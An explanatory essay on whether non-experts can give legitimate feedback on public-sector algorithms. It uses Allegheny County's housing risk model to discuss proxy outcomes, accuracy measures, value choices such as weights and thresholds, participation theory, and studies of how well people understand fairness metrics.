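# Can public agencies get legitimate feedback on complex algorithms from non-experts?

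## The question and a housing algorithm that illustrates it

Public agencies use algorithms to rank people for housing, screen reports of child abuse, allocate organs and flag benefit claims. Officials and researchers disagree about whether people with no technical training can give useful feedback on these algorithms. In one US county that uses an algorithm to rank homeless people for housing, a county outreach worker did not expect the public to have any feedback on it. A non-profit service provider said the county "doesn't actually get legitimate feedback on housing programs", and that this was intentional.

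Both remarks come from interviews by Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*. The provider was talking about housing programs in general, and the researchers interpret the complaint as covering the algorithm too. They gave the tool a pseudonym and didn't name the county, but the system they describe matches the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (which includes Pittsburgh) has used since August 2020.

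In this dispute, a non-expert is someone without training in statistics or machine learning, who may still know a great deal about the service or the circumstances the algorithm scores. Affected people are those an algorithm's output helps to make decisions about, such as applicants, parents, patients and claimants. Most of them are non-experts, as are many of the staff who work with the output every day.

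### How the tool worked at launch

Allegheny County has far fewer places in long-term housing programs than people who qualify for them. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), about 800 units became available in 2019, while more than 2,000 eligible households went through an assessment. More than half of those households would go without a place under any rule the county chose.

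The rule has changed several times. Housing providers used to choose their own clients. In 2015 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told local agencies to run a single referral system and put the most vulnerable people first. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *A Bumpy but Worthwhile Ride* (2021) recounts this change. The county began with first come, first served, and in January 2016 adopted a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT. It took up to 45 minutes, and staff had to ask people in a housing crisis whether they had exchanged sex for money, shared needles or tried to harm themselves. The county came to doubt the answers because many people with a jail stay on record had said they had never been in jail.

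The replacement is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely an event is for a given person. Its developers, at the Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, explained how they built it in the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020). They started from 5,531 old assessments, made between January 2016 and March 2017. For each adult they pulled more than 370 facts from the county's data warehouse as they stood on the day of the assessment, such as months in jail over the past year, psychiatric emergencies, child welfare referrals, nights in shelters, age, and the poverty rate in the person's ZIP code. They left race out. Then they looked at the following 12 months for three events:

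- at least one inpatient mental health stay paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes
- four or more emergency room visits
- at least one booking into the county jail

(Even this short list has a loose end. The technical report defines the second event as "more than four" visits and labels it "4+" in its tables; the county's FAQ says four or more.)

The developers fitted a separate model for each event, using a form of logistic regression that gives most facts no weight. The jail model uses 34 facts, the emergency room model 25 and the mental health model 77.

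At intake, a staff member confirms that the caller is homeless and eligible, then presses a button. Each model places the caller on a scale from 1 to 20. A 20 earns 5 points, 18 or 19 earns 4, 15 to 17 earns 3, 10 to 14 earns 2, and 5 to 9 earns 1. The software adds up the points and converts the sum into a score from 1 to 10, with cut-offs set so that about a tenth of applicants get each score. An invented applicant with a 20 for jail, a 16 for emergency rooms and a 7 for mental health has 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 points out of a possible 15. A second invented applicant with a 15 on all three scales also has 9 points, though none of the three risks is extreme.

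At launch, the county combined the score with a person's history of chronic homelessness (roughly, a disability plus a year or more without a home) to sort people into four priority groups on a waiting list. When a unit came free, staff went to the highest-priority group with anyone eligible and called the eligible person who had waited longest. Some units were only for veterans, young people or people fleeing domestic violence.

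For applicants with few records in the county, staff use an alternative questionnaire, which the developers built from the old VI-SPDAT questions after removing 39 that staff disliked asking or found repetitive. Like the algorithm, it gives a score from 1 to 10, and the higher of the two scores counts. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024), a study co-written by someone who led the tool's development, staff must use the questionnaire if the applicant's record is less than 90 days old, or if the applicant has just moved to the county, has not lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence and so may have been unable to use services.

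The developers expected this to happen in fewer than 10% of cases. Among single adults up to March 2022, it happened in about 18% of assessments (399 of roughly 2,200, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' counts), and in those cases staff still asked the kind of questions the county had wanted to drop. The rate was 24.5% for white applicants and 11.8% for Black applicants, largely because the county had less data on white applicants.

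Applicants cannot opt out of the score. Staff who think it is wrong can take the case to a conference with colleagues and, in rare cases, file a request for priority. But strict eligibility rules limit how far they can move anyone on the list. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with bail decisions and child abuse screening, where officials have considerably more discretion.

### What the score measures, and how well

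The county wants to prevent harm from living without a home. Databases record people's contacts with services, not this harm, so the model predicts proxy outcomes, which are recorded events that stand in for the harm or need. Two measures describe how well the model predicts these outcomes. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Precision is the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to have the outcome.

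An invented example shows how the three are related. Ten applicants each receive a different score from 1 to 10. Over the next year, four of them fall seriously ill. Two of the four, with scores of 10 and 8, go to the emergency room often enough to count. The other two, with scores of 3 and 2, don't go because they have no way to get to a hospital.

The records therefore show two people with an event and eight without, which makes 16 pairs of one person from each group. The person who scored 10 outranks all eight people without a recorded event, and the person who scored 8 outranks seven of them. That is 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. If the county has two units and houses the people who scored 10 and 9, one of the two has the recorded outcome, so precision is 50%.

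The same scores are little better than a coin toss when measured against illness itself. Four people were ill and six were not, which makes 24 pairs of one ill person and one well person. The ill person has the higher score in only 13 of those pairs, so the AUC is 0.54. This problem doesn't show up in the first calculation, which even counts the two low scores for the people who stayed home as correct.

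The developers knew about this problem, and their report gives almost the same example, in which people without transport use the emergency room less than their health would warrant. As a check, they compared the scores with deaths, which do not depend on anyone's use of services. People who scored 10 were about 3.6 times as likely to die within a year as people who scored lower. This is decent evidence that the score tracks something real, but it rests on few cases because only about 1.5% of the adults in the data died.

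The tool predicted its own proxies well at launch. On assessments that the developers had held back from training, its AUC was 0.83 for mental health stays, 0.79 for emergency room visits and 0.71 for jail bookings, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the old questionnaire. Precision among people with a score of 10 was 63%, 67% and 42% respectively. The last figure means that 58 out of every 100 people in the top group had no jail booking in the following year, but the group's 42% booking rate was still well above the 16% rate among all applicants. Precision is also limited when an event is rare. If 5 applicants in 100 will have the outcome and the county flags 10, even a perfect model cannot exceed 50%.

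### The choices inside the system

Someone had to decide each of the things described so far. Some of these decisions were technical, meaning that data could show which option worked better. Others were choices about values, which data can't settle, and several were both.

| Choice | What the county and its developers decided | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | House first the people most at risk of harm if they stay homeless | Value |
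| Proxy outcomes | Mental health stay, emergency room visits, jail booking | Both |
| Data | County service records, without race and without privately paid health care | Both |
| Model | Logistic regression, one model per event | Technical |
| Weights | The same points for each of the three events | Value |
| Threshold | Priority groups sized to the expected supply of units | Both |
| Use by staff | Questionnaire when records are thin; the higher score counts; case conferences | Both |
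| Appeals | Staff may question a score; applicants may not opt out | Value |

Other goals are defensible, though this one looks self-evident because HUD had already set most of it. A county could house the people who have waited longest, or choose by lottery. It could also house the people who would benefit most from a home, who aren't necessarily those at highest risk.

Technical and value questions are hardest to separate when choosing proxy outcomes. The developers built a fourth model, which predicted contact with substance use services and was the best by the usual measures, with an AUC of 0.86. They dropped it because high scores had no clear link with deaths, and because they reasoned that seeking treatment is a good step and so a doubtful sign of harm. They also considered predicting death directly but decided against it, partly because there were too few deaths and partly because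 they saw no good way to tell an applicant about such a score. They also dropped future homelessness, the most obvious target for a housing program. The county can see only whether someone returns to a shelter or meets an outreach team, and the models for those events were less accurate (AUCs of 0.66 to 0.72) and failed to identify people at higher risk of dying.

The county changed that last decision in 2025, when it added future homelessness to the model and gave it half the weight in the score, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains. Neither version of the weights follows from statistics. With equal points, a high-ranking risk of a jail booking moves a person up the list as far as an equally high-ranking risk of a psychiatric hospital stay. A reasonable person could object to that while accepting every number in the technical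 report.

The thresholds depend on how many housing units the county has. They also affect which small differences in score change a person's chance of getting housing. Under the updated model, single adults are most likely to get housing if they score 10, while the threshold for families is 7. For a single adult, going from 9 to 10 can therefore improve the chance of housing more than all the steps below it.

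Before launch, the developers ran a simulation that shows how much such choices affect who gets housing. They allocated the same 415 units for single people and youth twice, once by the old questionnaire and once by the new score, with the other rules unchanged. Only 176 people got a unit both times, and the other 239 units went to different people. The new score gave 76 more units to Black applicants and 56 fewer to chronically homeless people, so whether it improved the allocation depends on the goal.

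### When feedback counts as legitimate

Feedback on a system like this is legitimate only if the people giving it know enough about the system, they are the right people to ask, and the agency has left something open for them to change.

People can give informed feedback on a model without being able to fit a logistic regression. Someone who objects that a jail booking should not help a person get an apartment understands the part of the model that matters for that objection. By contrast, a complaint that the Allegheny model uses race as a predictor is factually wrong. How much people need to know depends on which row of the table is under discussion, and whether they know it depends largely on what the agency has explained.

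Identifying the right people to consult is harder than it looks because applicants compete for the same units. The jail model helps people with long jail records at the expense of those who have stayed out of jail. Newcomers with no records care about the questionnaire, which lifelong residents may never see. A panel of national experts in homelessness may be very well informed but include none of these people, and a focus group in one shelter will include only some of them.

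*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is still the standard reference on whether public feedback can change anything. Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation for a HUD urban program, ranked the ways officials involve the public on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how much power the public gets. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, "tokenism", because people may hear and be heard without any assurance that officials will act on what they say. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

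For algorithms, the useful distinctions are between informing, consultation and shared decision-making, which begins at the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder. Allegheny County informs the public when its Department of Human Services posts technical reports and an outside audit on its web page *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*. The county consults when it asks homeless people in a focus group what they think of the tool but makes the decision itself. Shared decision-making would require, for instance, a board that included current applicants and had to agree before the county changed the predicted events or their weights.

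Arnstein's examples already involved technical complexity, half a century before anyone scored housing applicants by machine. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents noticed that a plan for six small playgrounds put four in the white district and two in the Black district, though the neighborhood was half white and half Black. An official answered with a long explanation of costs per square foot and available property. Most of the residents did not follow it, and they approved the plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed. The residents had spotted the problem but had no way to check the official's answer. In another of her cases, surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds most. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else was on offer, and Arnstein suspected that the option of free health insurance would have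 changed the ranking.

She acknowledged that the ladder treats officials and citizens as two uniform blocs when both contain rival interests, and that the real world might have 150 rungs. The ladder also measures only power, so a badly informed board with a veto would rank higher than a careful consultation that led an agency to drop a bad proxy. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, avoids this by separating who takes part, how they talk and decide together, and how their discussions connect to policy, so a process can do well on one dimension and badly on another.

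The two people in the Pennsylvania interviews may therefore both be right. The county worker doubted that outsiders would know enough to comment on the algorithm, and the provider doubted that the county wanted comments except on terms it had already set. Each problem could make the other worse, since officials who expect nothing useful have little reason to explain the system, and people will have little to say about its design if nobody has explained it to them.

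## The arguments for and against in principle

Doubts like the county worker's are much older than housing algorithms. Lawyers, psychologists and sociologists have argued for decades about how much say the public should have over nuclear power, pesticides and drug trials. Most of the arguments about public feedback on algorithms, and the best-known cases on either side, come from those disputes.

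### The case against asking non-experts

A model can be wrong in ways that nobody can see from outside. To know whether the Allegheny mental health model's AUC of 0.83 is sound, someone has to check that the developers kept the test assessments out of the training data, that every fact about a person dates from before the assessment, and that the figure holds for small groups as well as overall. These questions have right answers, but knowing a lot about homelessness doesn't help much in finding them, and people who need a place to sleep that night have less time than most to try. Even Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), who call for far more public deliberation about algorithms in their position paper *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, accept that members of the public lack technical training and subject knowledge and have very little time.

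People also misjudge risks, sometimes badly. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's ranking of health risks with its own experts' ranking. The public put nuclear waste, reactor accidents, factories that pollute rivers, and toxic waste dumps near the top, but the experts did not rate any of these as a high concern. The public put indoor radon and indoor air pollution at the bottom, while the experts rated both high. The EPA noted that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opens with this story in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, and concludes that because people are prone to error, sensible policy will follow the statistical evidence and not ordinary opinion.

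Sunstein places Stephen Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) on the same side. Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued that public alarm pushes Congress and the agencies into spending heavily on small risks. He proposed letting a small, insulated group of career officials set priorities.

These errors come partly from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In Slovic's studies, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. Strong feelings make this worse. Sunstein (2002) cites an experiment in which people who reacted emotionally to an outcome paid little attention to its probability. Discussion may not help, because like-minded people tend to come out of it with more extreme views, an effect psychologists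 call group polarization. If this carries over to algorithms, one child's death after a low score from a screening tool could outweigh years of ordinary results in people's minds, and a meeting of people who dislike the tool could leave them disliking it more.

Individuals also see too few cases to judge the model's accuracy. An applicant knows one outcome, and even a shelter worker who knows 20 people who scored 10 has far too small a sample. Based on the tool's launch figures, about 8 of the 20 should have a jail booking within a year, but chance alone could easily produce any number from 4 to 13. The worker might mistakenly conclude that the model is wrong four times out of five, or that it is right two times out of three.

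Truck drivers made the same mistake when the US Department of Transportation proposed replacing their handwritten logs with electronic recorders. *Knowledge in the People* (Farina, Epstein and colleagues, 2012) reproduces many of their comments, including one from a driver who had driven two million miles without an accident and asked what the device was going to help him with. That is a fair question about his own truck, but it isn't evidence about whether recorders would prevent crashes across the industry.

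The people who comment are rarely representative of those affected. Advocacy groups can generate hundreds of thousands of comments on a federal rule, and Farina and colleagues, who favor wider participation, consider such comments neither informative nor a reliable sign of what informed citizens want. People missing from an algorithm's data may also be missing from the comments. For example, an applicant who can't get to a hospital has no emergency room visits for the model to count, and can't get to a public meeting either. But these problems come more from relying on open invitations than from the public itself. Cuéllar (2005) argues in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* that agencies could feasibly use other designs to learn how informed members of the public react to a rule.

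Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, object that consultation can become "participation-washing", in which an organization uses signs of public involvement to make a design look accepted. This objection applies regardless of the public's competence. Their examples come mostly from other fields. Some cities began to require participation workshops before approving building projects, and the workshops could turn into performances in which the experts ignored what people told them. In international development, agencies treated participation as a way to overcome local resistance. Companies have a milder version of the problem. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large US corporations in the 1970s and 80s involved users in designing office technology and got better products, but the arrangement was very unlikely to give those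 users any power.

Officials can also pick which kinds of participation to allow. Rahman (2026) connects the recent autocratic turn in US government with officials bypassing some forms of participation and weaponizing others.

If the charge of participation-washing is right, a hollow consultation is worse than none, because the agency can later tell a court or a reporter that it consulted the public. Sloane and colleagues want organizations to design each consultation for its setting and, where they claim to be pursuing justice, to commit to long partnerships, but don't conclude that agencies should stop consulting. *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2014) warns that making it easier to comment online has not, so far, reliably produced better policy.

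### The case for asking them

Someone still has to decide what the model is for. Training in statistics qualifies a person to estimate how often people with a given score are booked into jail, but it gives them no authority on whether a likely booking should move anyone up a housing list.

Senator Joe Biden made a similar point at Breyer's 1994 confirmation hearing, in remarks that Sunstein quotes. Biden said that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear power but still fear reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to suppose that they would change their values if they saw the cost-benefit analysis.

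Slovic has data for this view. He found that experts mostly count deaths, while the public also cares whether a risk is involuntary, uncontrollable, unfairly shared or especially dreaded. He considers this a "rival rationality" that deserves respect. Sunstein doubts this interpretation because Slovic's team supplied those factors and asked for ratings on seven-point scales; participants did not raise them unprompted. The factors also don't seem to explain the rankings well. People ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th out of 90 hazards, although smoking is about as voluntary as using marijuana. Perhaps they were only trying to estimate deaths and made mistakes.

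Still, Sunstein concedes a good deal. He calls experts "genuinely obtuse" to the extent that they look only at the number of lives, and he would bring people's values into policy as far as those values survive reflection. He also reports a finding that should worry any agency that lets a developer assess its own tool. Toxicologists who work for industry are far more optimistic about chemical risks than toxicologists in government or universities. (The gap between toxicologists and the public was much bigger than the gap among toxicologists.)

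*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) replies to Sunstein that regulating a risk also means endorsing one contested view of how to live over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. It grants that hiding this may be the best defense of Sunstein's program, since it keeps a divisive fight out of the law.

Affected people may also know things the experts need about how a rule or system works in practice, because they live or work under it. Farina and colleagues call this situated knowledge. In the best-known case, rain in May 1986 brought radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Officials and scientists first dismissed the effects as negligible. On June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, supposedly for about three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely.

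*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on interviews with the farmers to reconstruct what went wrong. The scientists based their predictions on observations of clay soils, which bind cesium and keep it out of plants. The hills are acid peat, where plants keep taking up cesium and sheep keep eating it. This error came to light over the next two years as scientists tried to explain why the levels stayed high, and Wynne does not credit the farmers with spotting it.

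The farmers' expertise was in hill sheep. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether bentonite, a mineral, would bind the cesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which is so scarce that, in one farmer's words, it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

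The farmers' record on the source of the cesium is more mixed. Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, where the authorities had been secretive about a fire in 1957. Scientists insisted that the mix of isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the cesium came from there. The rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and old weapons tests. So the farmers were partly right, but they had no way to measure where the cesium came from and relied largely on their distrust of people who had misled them before.

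The biologist Lewis Wolpert was not persuaded by this kind of research. In *Woolly thinking in the field*, his Times Higher Education review of a book Wynne co-edited, he concluded from the book's interviews that local people had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. The editors replied in the same publication, in *Lessons at the sharp end* (1996), that scientists' understanding of the public matters at least as much as the public's understanding of science. Both points apply to the Cumbrian farmers, who were experts on grazing but not on isotopes.

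Other non-experts have gone further and learned the science. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how AIDS activists in the United States taught themselves virology and trial design. They told researchers that desperate patients were sharing pills and taking other drugs on the side, and argued for trials that had looser entry rules and that patients would follow. By the early 1990s they had seats on the committees that planned federally funded trials. Their success complicates the case for consulting non-experts, because by then these activists had gained expertise of their own, and some other activists felt they had lost touch with ordinary patients.

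The truck drivers' comments are closer to the problems of an algorithm. They come from Regulation Room, a website where Farina and colleagues explained proposed federal rules in plain language and moderators helped newcomers comment on them. One driver wrote that an electronic system showed his dispatcher that the truck had been parked for ten hours. The dispatcher, who didn't know how long he had slept, woke him at 2:30 a.m. and told him to get going. Another driver replied with a similar story. A third objected that the department was counting trivial logbook errors as evidence of "fatigued driving".

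These complaints are about using parked time as a proxy for rest and paperwork errors as a proxy for fatigue. The drivers could explain without statistics why neither was a good measure.

Individuals on the site also sometimes disagreed with the organizations that represent them. Disability groups strongly supported a rule to make airport check-in kiosks accessible. Some disabled travelers opposed it because they needed staff to help them to the gate and expected more kiosks to mean fewer staff. An agency that had consulted only the organizations would have missed this objection.

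Farina and colleagues acknowledge that stories are hard to use, because an agency has to work out whether a story is true, whether it is typical and what it implies for the rule. Two drivers can't establish how often dispatchers wake people up, but they can point out the problem to an analyst who might never have thought to count it.

The remaining argument doesn't depend on participants having special knowledge. Daniel Fiorino, a political scientist who worked at the EPA, gave three grounds for public participation in his 1990 article *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk*. The substantive ground is that ordinary people's judgments about risk can be as sound as experts', or sounder. The instrumental ground is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The normative ground is that citizens of a democracy are entitled to a say in decisions that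 govern them.

Evidence about how well people understand algorithms mostly bears on the substantive ground. It can't refute the normative one, just as courts still hear tenants even though most of them lose. The instrumental ground is the easiest to abuse, since an agency that only wants people to accept its decision may be able to win their acceptance by consulting them just for show.

### Collins and Evans's middle position

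In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) tried to accept Wynne's findings about the farmers without concluding that everyone is an expert. Sociologists had established that people without credentials can contribute to technical decisions, but they had not explained how far that participation should extend, which Collins and Evans call the problem of extension.

Collins and Evans begin their solution by dropping the phrase "lay expertise", which they regard as an oxymoron. People like the farmers are experts because of their experience, even though they have no certificates. They belong to small specialist groups and are not spread throughout the population. By the same standard, a physicist with no background in soil chemistry is an ordinary citizen on that subject. Everyone with a stake in the decision keeps a political say in it, but Collins and Evans treat this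 as a right separate from expertise.

In Allegheny County, this would give a technical role to intake workers who know which questions people avoid answering, and to people who have lived on the street and know why someone seriously ill might stay away from a hospital. A professor of medicine who has never worked with homeless patients or predictive models would not have that role. The weights would be a political matter, and nobody's training would give them a greater say.

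Wynne thinks this starts too late, after someone has already decided what the question is. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), he accepts that scientists know more than other people about technical questions within their training. But he objects that officials tend to define public disputes about technology as disputes about risk, so that anyone with a different concern appears to have misunderstood the risk. The county's algorithm estimates who would face the most harm without a unit. An applicant may think the real question is why there are 800 units for more than 2,000 households, and expertise on the score, certified or not, won't help them get that question onto the agenda.

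Collins and Evans can answer that framing the question belongs to the political side of their scheme. In a later summary, they describe their theory as a defense against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. Wynne responds that the political and technical sides can't be separated so neatly, because political choices reach the public labeled as science.

The Allegheny tool supports Wynne on this point. Its developers dropped the substance use model partly because of a finding about deaths and partly because of a value judgment about treatment, and both reasons appear in the same technical report. But Wynne is less helpful on a narrower problem officials also face. If an applicant says the score underrates newcomers and a statistician disagrees, someone has to find out who is right, and Collins and Evans at least suggest whom to ask.

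### Which choices the expertise objection reaches

The choices inside the housing algorithm make it possible to be more exact about where technical training matters.

| Choice | What takes technical training | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Estimating who comes to harm without housing | Whether to put risk, waiting time or likely benefit first |
| Proxy outcomes | Testing how well the model predicts an event, and whether the event tracks deaths | Whether the event should earn someone a home; why some people never show up in the records |
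| Data | Measuring gaps and errors across thousands of records | Spotting an error in one's own record; which records are fair to use |
| Model | Nearly everything | Whether staff must be able to explain a score |
| Weights | Working out who gains and loses from a change | How much each harm should count |
| Threshold | Counting the errors at each cut-off | Which errors are worse |
| Use by staff | Testing whether overrides improve decisions | How interviews go in practice; when a person should be able to overrule a score |
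| Appeals | Tracking how often appeals succeed, and for whom | Whether applicants should have them |

The expertise objection applies to almost all of one row, the choice of model, and to part of every other row. That is much less than the whole algorithm, which is what people usually say the public can't understand. But every row involves some technical work, so people still have to work with the numbers even when they call something a value choice. In Arnstein's playground example, the Providence residents needed their own adviser to check the official's figures.

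The other objections also apply to some choices more than others. Misjudging risk matters when people have to estimate how often something happens, as when they choose a proxy or a threshold. It matters less when they set the weights, provided that someone gives them the frequencies. It also affects officials, who in Sunstein's view are as prone to the availability heuristic as anyone else.

Self-interest is the biggest problem when people comment on the weights, because one applicant's gain is another's loss. It is the smallest problem when they comment on the data, because a person's own case is the evidence. Unrepresentative turnout is a serious problem if the agency is counting votes but a minor one if it is looking for faults. The farmers' warning about fences, for example, was correct no matter how few of them gave it.

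Situated knowledge has limits too. It is most useful on questions about proxies, data and use by staff, and of little help in choosing between two forms of regression. It also can't settle how outcomes should be weighted, because someone can know a lot about jail without knowing how much a jail booking should count relative to a psychiatric emergency. On that question, people's only basis for taking part is their claim to a say. The charge of participation-washing applies to any decision that an agency had already made before it invited comments.

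### False alarms and missed cases

The choice of threshold shows most clearly how a technical question can become a question of values. Suppose a child protection agency receives 1,000 reports in a year, and in 100 of them a child will come to serious harm unless someone investigates. A model scores every report, and the agency must choose the threshold above which it investigates.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
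|---|---|---|
| Families investigated | 300 | 120 |
| Children at risk found | 80 | 50 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 220 | 70 |

The low cut-off finds 30 more children than the high one and creates 150 more false alarms, or five for every extra child. It is therefore better if a missed case is more than five times as bad as a false alarm, and worse if it is less than that.

There is a general rule behind this. Call the ratio *k*, so that a missed case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and call the chance of harm in a given report *p*. Leaving the family alone has an expected cost of *p* × *k*, and investigating has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, the chance that the investigation was unnecessary. The agency should investigate when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which works out as *p* > 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 5, it should investigate any report with a risk above about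 17%. If *k* is 20, the cut-off falls to about 5%. (This assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that investigating prevents the harm, both of which are questions for specialists.)

Statisticians can supply every number here except *k*. Picking the cut-off with the fewest mistakes doesn't avoid the issue, because a simple count treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, which sets *k* to 1. That count leads to the absurd result that the low cut-off, with 240 mistakes, and the high one, with 120, are both worse than never investigating anybody, with 100. A technical team that reports "90% accuracy" for never investigating anybody has made a value judgment, probably without noticing. Shen and colleagues raise the same issue about software that predicts reoffending, where decision makers may care more about accuracy and defendants more about false positives.

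Facts can inform *k*. Parents can explain what an investigation does to a family, and records can show how many investigations end with a child in foster care. But these facts can't settle how many frightened families should count as much as one injured child. Parents shouldn't set *k* alone, because false alarms fall on them and the children in the missed cases can't take part in the decision.

The arithmetic is still useful when people start weighing values, because it helps them see what their values commit them to. Someone who says that no number of false alarms could outweigh protecting one child has to accept investigating all 1,000 families, 900 of them needlessly. Many people would reconsider their view once they saw that.

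Parents in New York did something similar over asbestos in schools, in an example Sunstein takes from the political scientist Howard Margolis. They demanded its removal, although experts thought the risk was small. They changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks. Surveys before and after the closures would have found opposite public values, so an agency has to show people the trade-off before asking what they think about errors.

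Allegheny County can't find more of the people at risk by accepting more false alarms, because the supply of housing units fixes how many people it can house. Instead, it has to decide which of two people should get a unit when one is likely to end up in jail and the other in a psychiatric ward.

### What each side predicts

Sunstein suggests separating mistakes from values by asking people how many deaths different hazards cause. If their estimates match the experts' but they still rank the hazards differently, they probably disagree about values. If their estimates are wrong in the same direction as their rankings, the dispute is probably about facts. The same approach would work for algorithms. An agency would explain how an algorithm works and how often it errs, then see which objections remain.

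Skeptics should expect few objections to remain after a clear explanation of the model. They should also expect people to fail basic questions about it even then, to give different answers when someone mentions a vivid case, and to favor whichever rule would help them personally. Supporters should expect objections to proxies and weights to remain after the explanation, some of them from people who stand to lose if the agency agrees. They should also be able to point to faults that affected people reported first and analysts then confirmed in the data, as with the fenced sheep.

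Collins and Evans's theory implies that useful technical criticism will come from people with direct experience of the service, and rarely from a random sample of residents. If Wynne is right, many people will set aside the agency's question and talk instead about the shortage of housing, or about whether a machine should be scoring them at all.

The charge of participation-washing is the easiest to check, at least where an agency keeps dated records. If the charge is true, the only changes to the design after a consultation will be ones the agency had already planned.

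## Experiments on what non-experts understand and can assess

Researchers have used quizzes to test whether non-experts can answer basic questions about a model after someone has explained it to them. Skeptics expect them to fail. Researchers have also given non-experts harder tasks, such as judging a child protection model, choosing between AI systems for a hospital, and looking for faults in software already in use.

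### Understanding a rule and approving of it

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained fairness rules for hiring to people in everyday language, then gave them a nine-question quiz. The rules are standard definitions of fairness in computer science, and an invented case shows how they differ. Sixty men and 40 women apply for 20 jobs. Thirty of the men and 10 of the women are qualified, and the employer makes offers only to qualified people.

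| Rule | What must be equal for men and women | Who gets the 20 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants who get an offer | 12 men, 8 women |
| Equal opportunity, false-negative version | The share of qualified applicants the employer turns down | 15 men, 5 women |
| Equal opportunity, false-positive version | The share of unqualified applicants who get an offer | Any split, since the share is zero for both |
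| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error | 15 men, 5 women |

Under demographic parity, this employer rejects 60% of the qualified men but only 20% of the qualified women, so it can't also satisfy the false-negative rule.

In August 2019, 147 members of an online panel, chosen to roughly resemble the US population, read about demographic parity alone. One question asked whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't. For example, if the rule requires offers to 12 men and 8 women, but the 20 strongest applicants are 15 men and 5 women, the manager has to pass over three of those men. The average score was 6.2 out of 9, but seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing on those would give 3.5 correct answers on average.

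For a second survey, in early 2020, the team added pictures and assigned 349 people at random to one of the four rules. Some questions turned out to be poor measures of understanding, and the team dropped them. On the remaining questions the average score was 53%, which may not be far above guessing. Allowing for education, scores were highest for demographic parity and 11 percentage points lower for the false-negative rule. The gaps for the other two rules were too small to pass the team's statistical test. (Only four of the nine questions survived for the false-negative rule, so its scores are the shakiest.)

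Several people wrote that they couldn't see why an employer would turn down a qualified applicant, so some of the confusion may have come from the hiring story rather than the statistics. The same rule might be easier to grasp if it were applied to missed cases of child abuse.

Education mattered too. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school, but a high school diploma alone made no difference. If an agency relies on a written explanation, many of the people its algorithm evaluates will probably not understand the explanation.

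People were also unreliable judges of their own understanding. Those who felt confident about the rule scored higher in the first survey, but confidence was unrelated to score in the second. In the first survey, 57 of the 146 people who answered a question about their method said they had relied at least partly on their own idea of a fair decision. These people got about two fewer questions right than those who applied the rule they had been given, and they were worse at explaining it. Saha and colleagues therefore conclude that they had misunderstood the rule rather than rejected it.

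The most important finding for public agencies is that people who disagreed with the rule tended to understand it better. In the first survey, they averaged 7.0 correct answers, while people who agreed with it averaged 5.5. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may also see its awkward trade-off. They also raise the more worrying possibility that the people who understand least are the least likely to protest.

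Their second survey supports this less strongly. They asked people directly whether they liked the rule, and the correlation between liking it and the quiz score was only −0.11, or about 1% of the variation. With a correlation this weak, an agency can infer almost nothing about whether someone understood a rule from whether they approve of it.

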